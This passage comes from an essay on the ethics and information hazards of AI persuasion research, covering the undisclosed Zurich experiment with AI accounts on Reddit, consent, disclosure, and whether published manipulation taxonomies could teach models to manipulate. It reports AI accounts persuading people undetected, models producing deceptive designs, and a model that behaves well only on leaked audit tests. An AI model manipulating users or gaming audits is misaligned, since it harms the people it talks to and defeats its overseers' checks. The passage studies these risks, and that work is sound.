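Nobody in this dispute said the results should be withheld because manipulators could use them. In a statement quoted by BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment*, the moderators argued that publication would encourage more experiments on people who had not agreed to take part. That argument is about consent and would apply equally to a study with harmless findings. The same goes for the paper in Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, whose authors retracted it after it distressed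 the online community they had studied.

Other teams have obtained participants' consent and still published equally alarming results. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments whose consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate. The researchers did not hide that participants were talking to an AI, and they corrected the false claims before anyone left. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human experts without telling participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, but the participants had agreed to be in an experiment. So researchers can hide the use of AI from people who have consented to a study. Consent does make the experiments somewhat less realistic, as noted in the Zurich draft, because paid volunteers who know they are being watched may behave differently.

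The draft contains a finding, a call for platforms to detect such accounts, and a description of how the system worked. If information hazard is the only concern, only the description might justify restricting access. The finding gives manipulators little, since Hackenburg and colleagues and others openly published similar results. Guessing people's personal traits added only about one percentage point, well within the margin of error, so a manipulator would learn mainly that profiling may not be worth the effort.

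A decision based on hazard would have restricted only the technical account and allowed the finding and the call for detection to be published. Withholding the whole paper protected very little, because Retraction Watch had downloaded the draft and linked to its own copy after the researchers closed access to theirs. It also prevented a peer review that might have dealt with the deleted posts. Withholding the paper may still have been right as a penalty for experimenting without consent.

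Reddit was the obvious party to notify, but it said it had not known about the experiment in advance. It later improved its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. A team working with Reddit's knowledge and its users' consent could have told the company how the team's accounts went unnoticed and given it time to respond before publishing. That would have been close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, since Reddit can change how it screens accounts, even though it can't change how readily its users trust a stranger.

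### Whether published lists teach the models

A taxonomy posted online may end up in the text developers use to train language models. Models could then learn to manipulate from a document meant to expose manipulation, even if no human manipulator ever read it.

There is little evidence for this. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may favour certain deceptive designs because they are common in training data or easy to code. They tested neither explanation, and the first concerns existing web pages more than researchers' lists. The models also did not simply copy real shops. Tactics based on social pressure or common biases, including low-stock warnings, made up 91% of the deceptive designs in Mathur's survey of real shops but only 14% of those the models produced. Part of that gap comes from the methods used, since Mathur's team searched for text on whole websites, while Chen's examined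 separate components and the models' explanations of them.

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues gave two of the models a short list of deceptive practices and told them to avoid these. Deceptive designs appeared in 33 of 72 components, compared with 39 of 72 without the list. The difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that describing the tactics made the models use them more. This may not hold for models trained on such a list, since these models only read it, alongside an instruction to avoid the tactics.

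A direct test would be to train two small models on the same text, adding the taxonomies for only one, then compare how often each manipulates people and how well each recognises manipulation. The taxonomies might increase both. Their effect on a large model would probably be slight, because its training data already includes so much sales advice and advertising.

Leakage into training data is a more serious problem for test materials. If a model has trained on the conversations that an auditor uses to check for manipulation, it may behave well on those and badly on everything else. An auditor has a reason to keep test scripts off the open web even when a manipulator would learn nothing from them.
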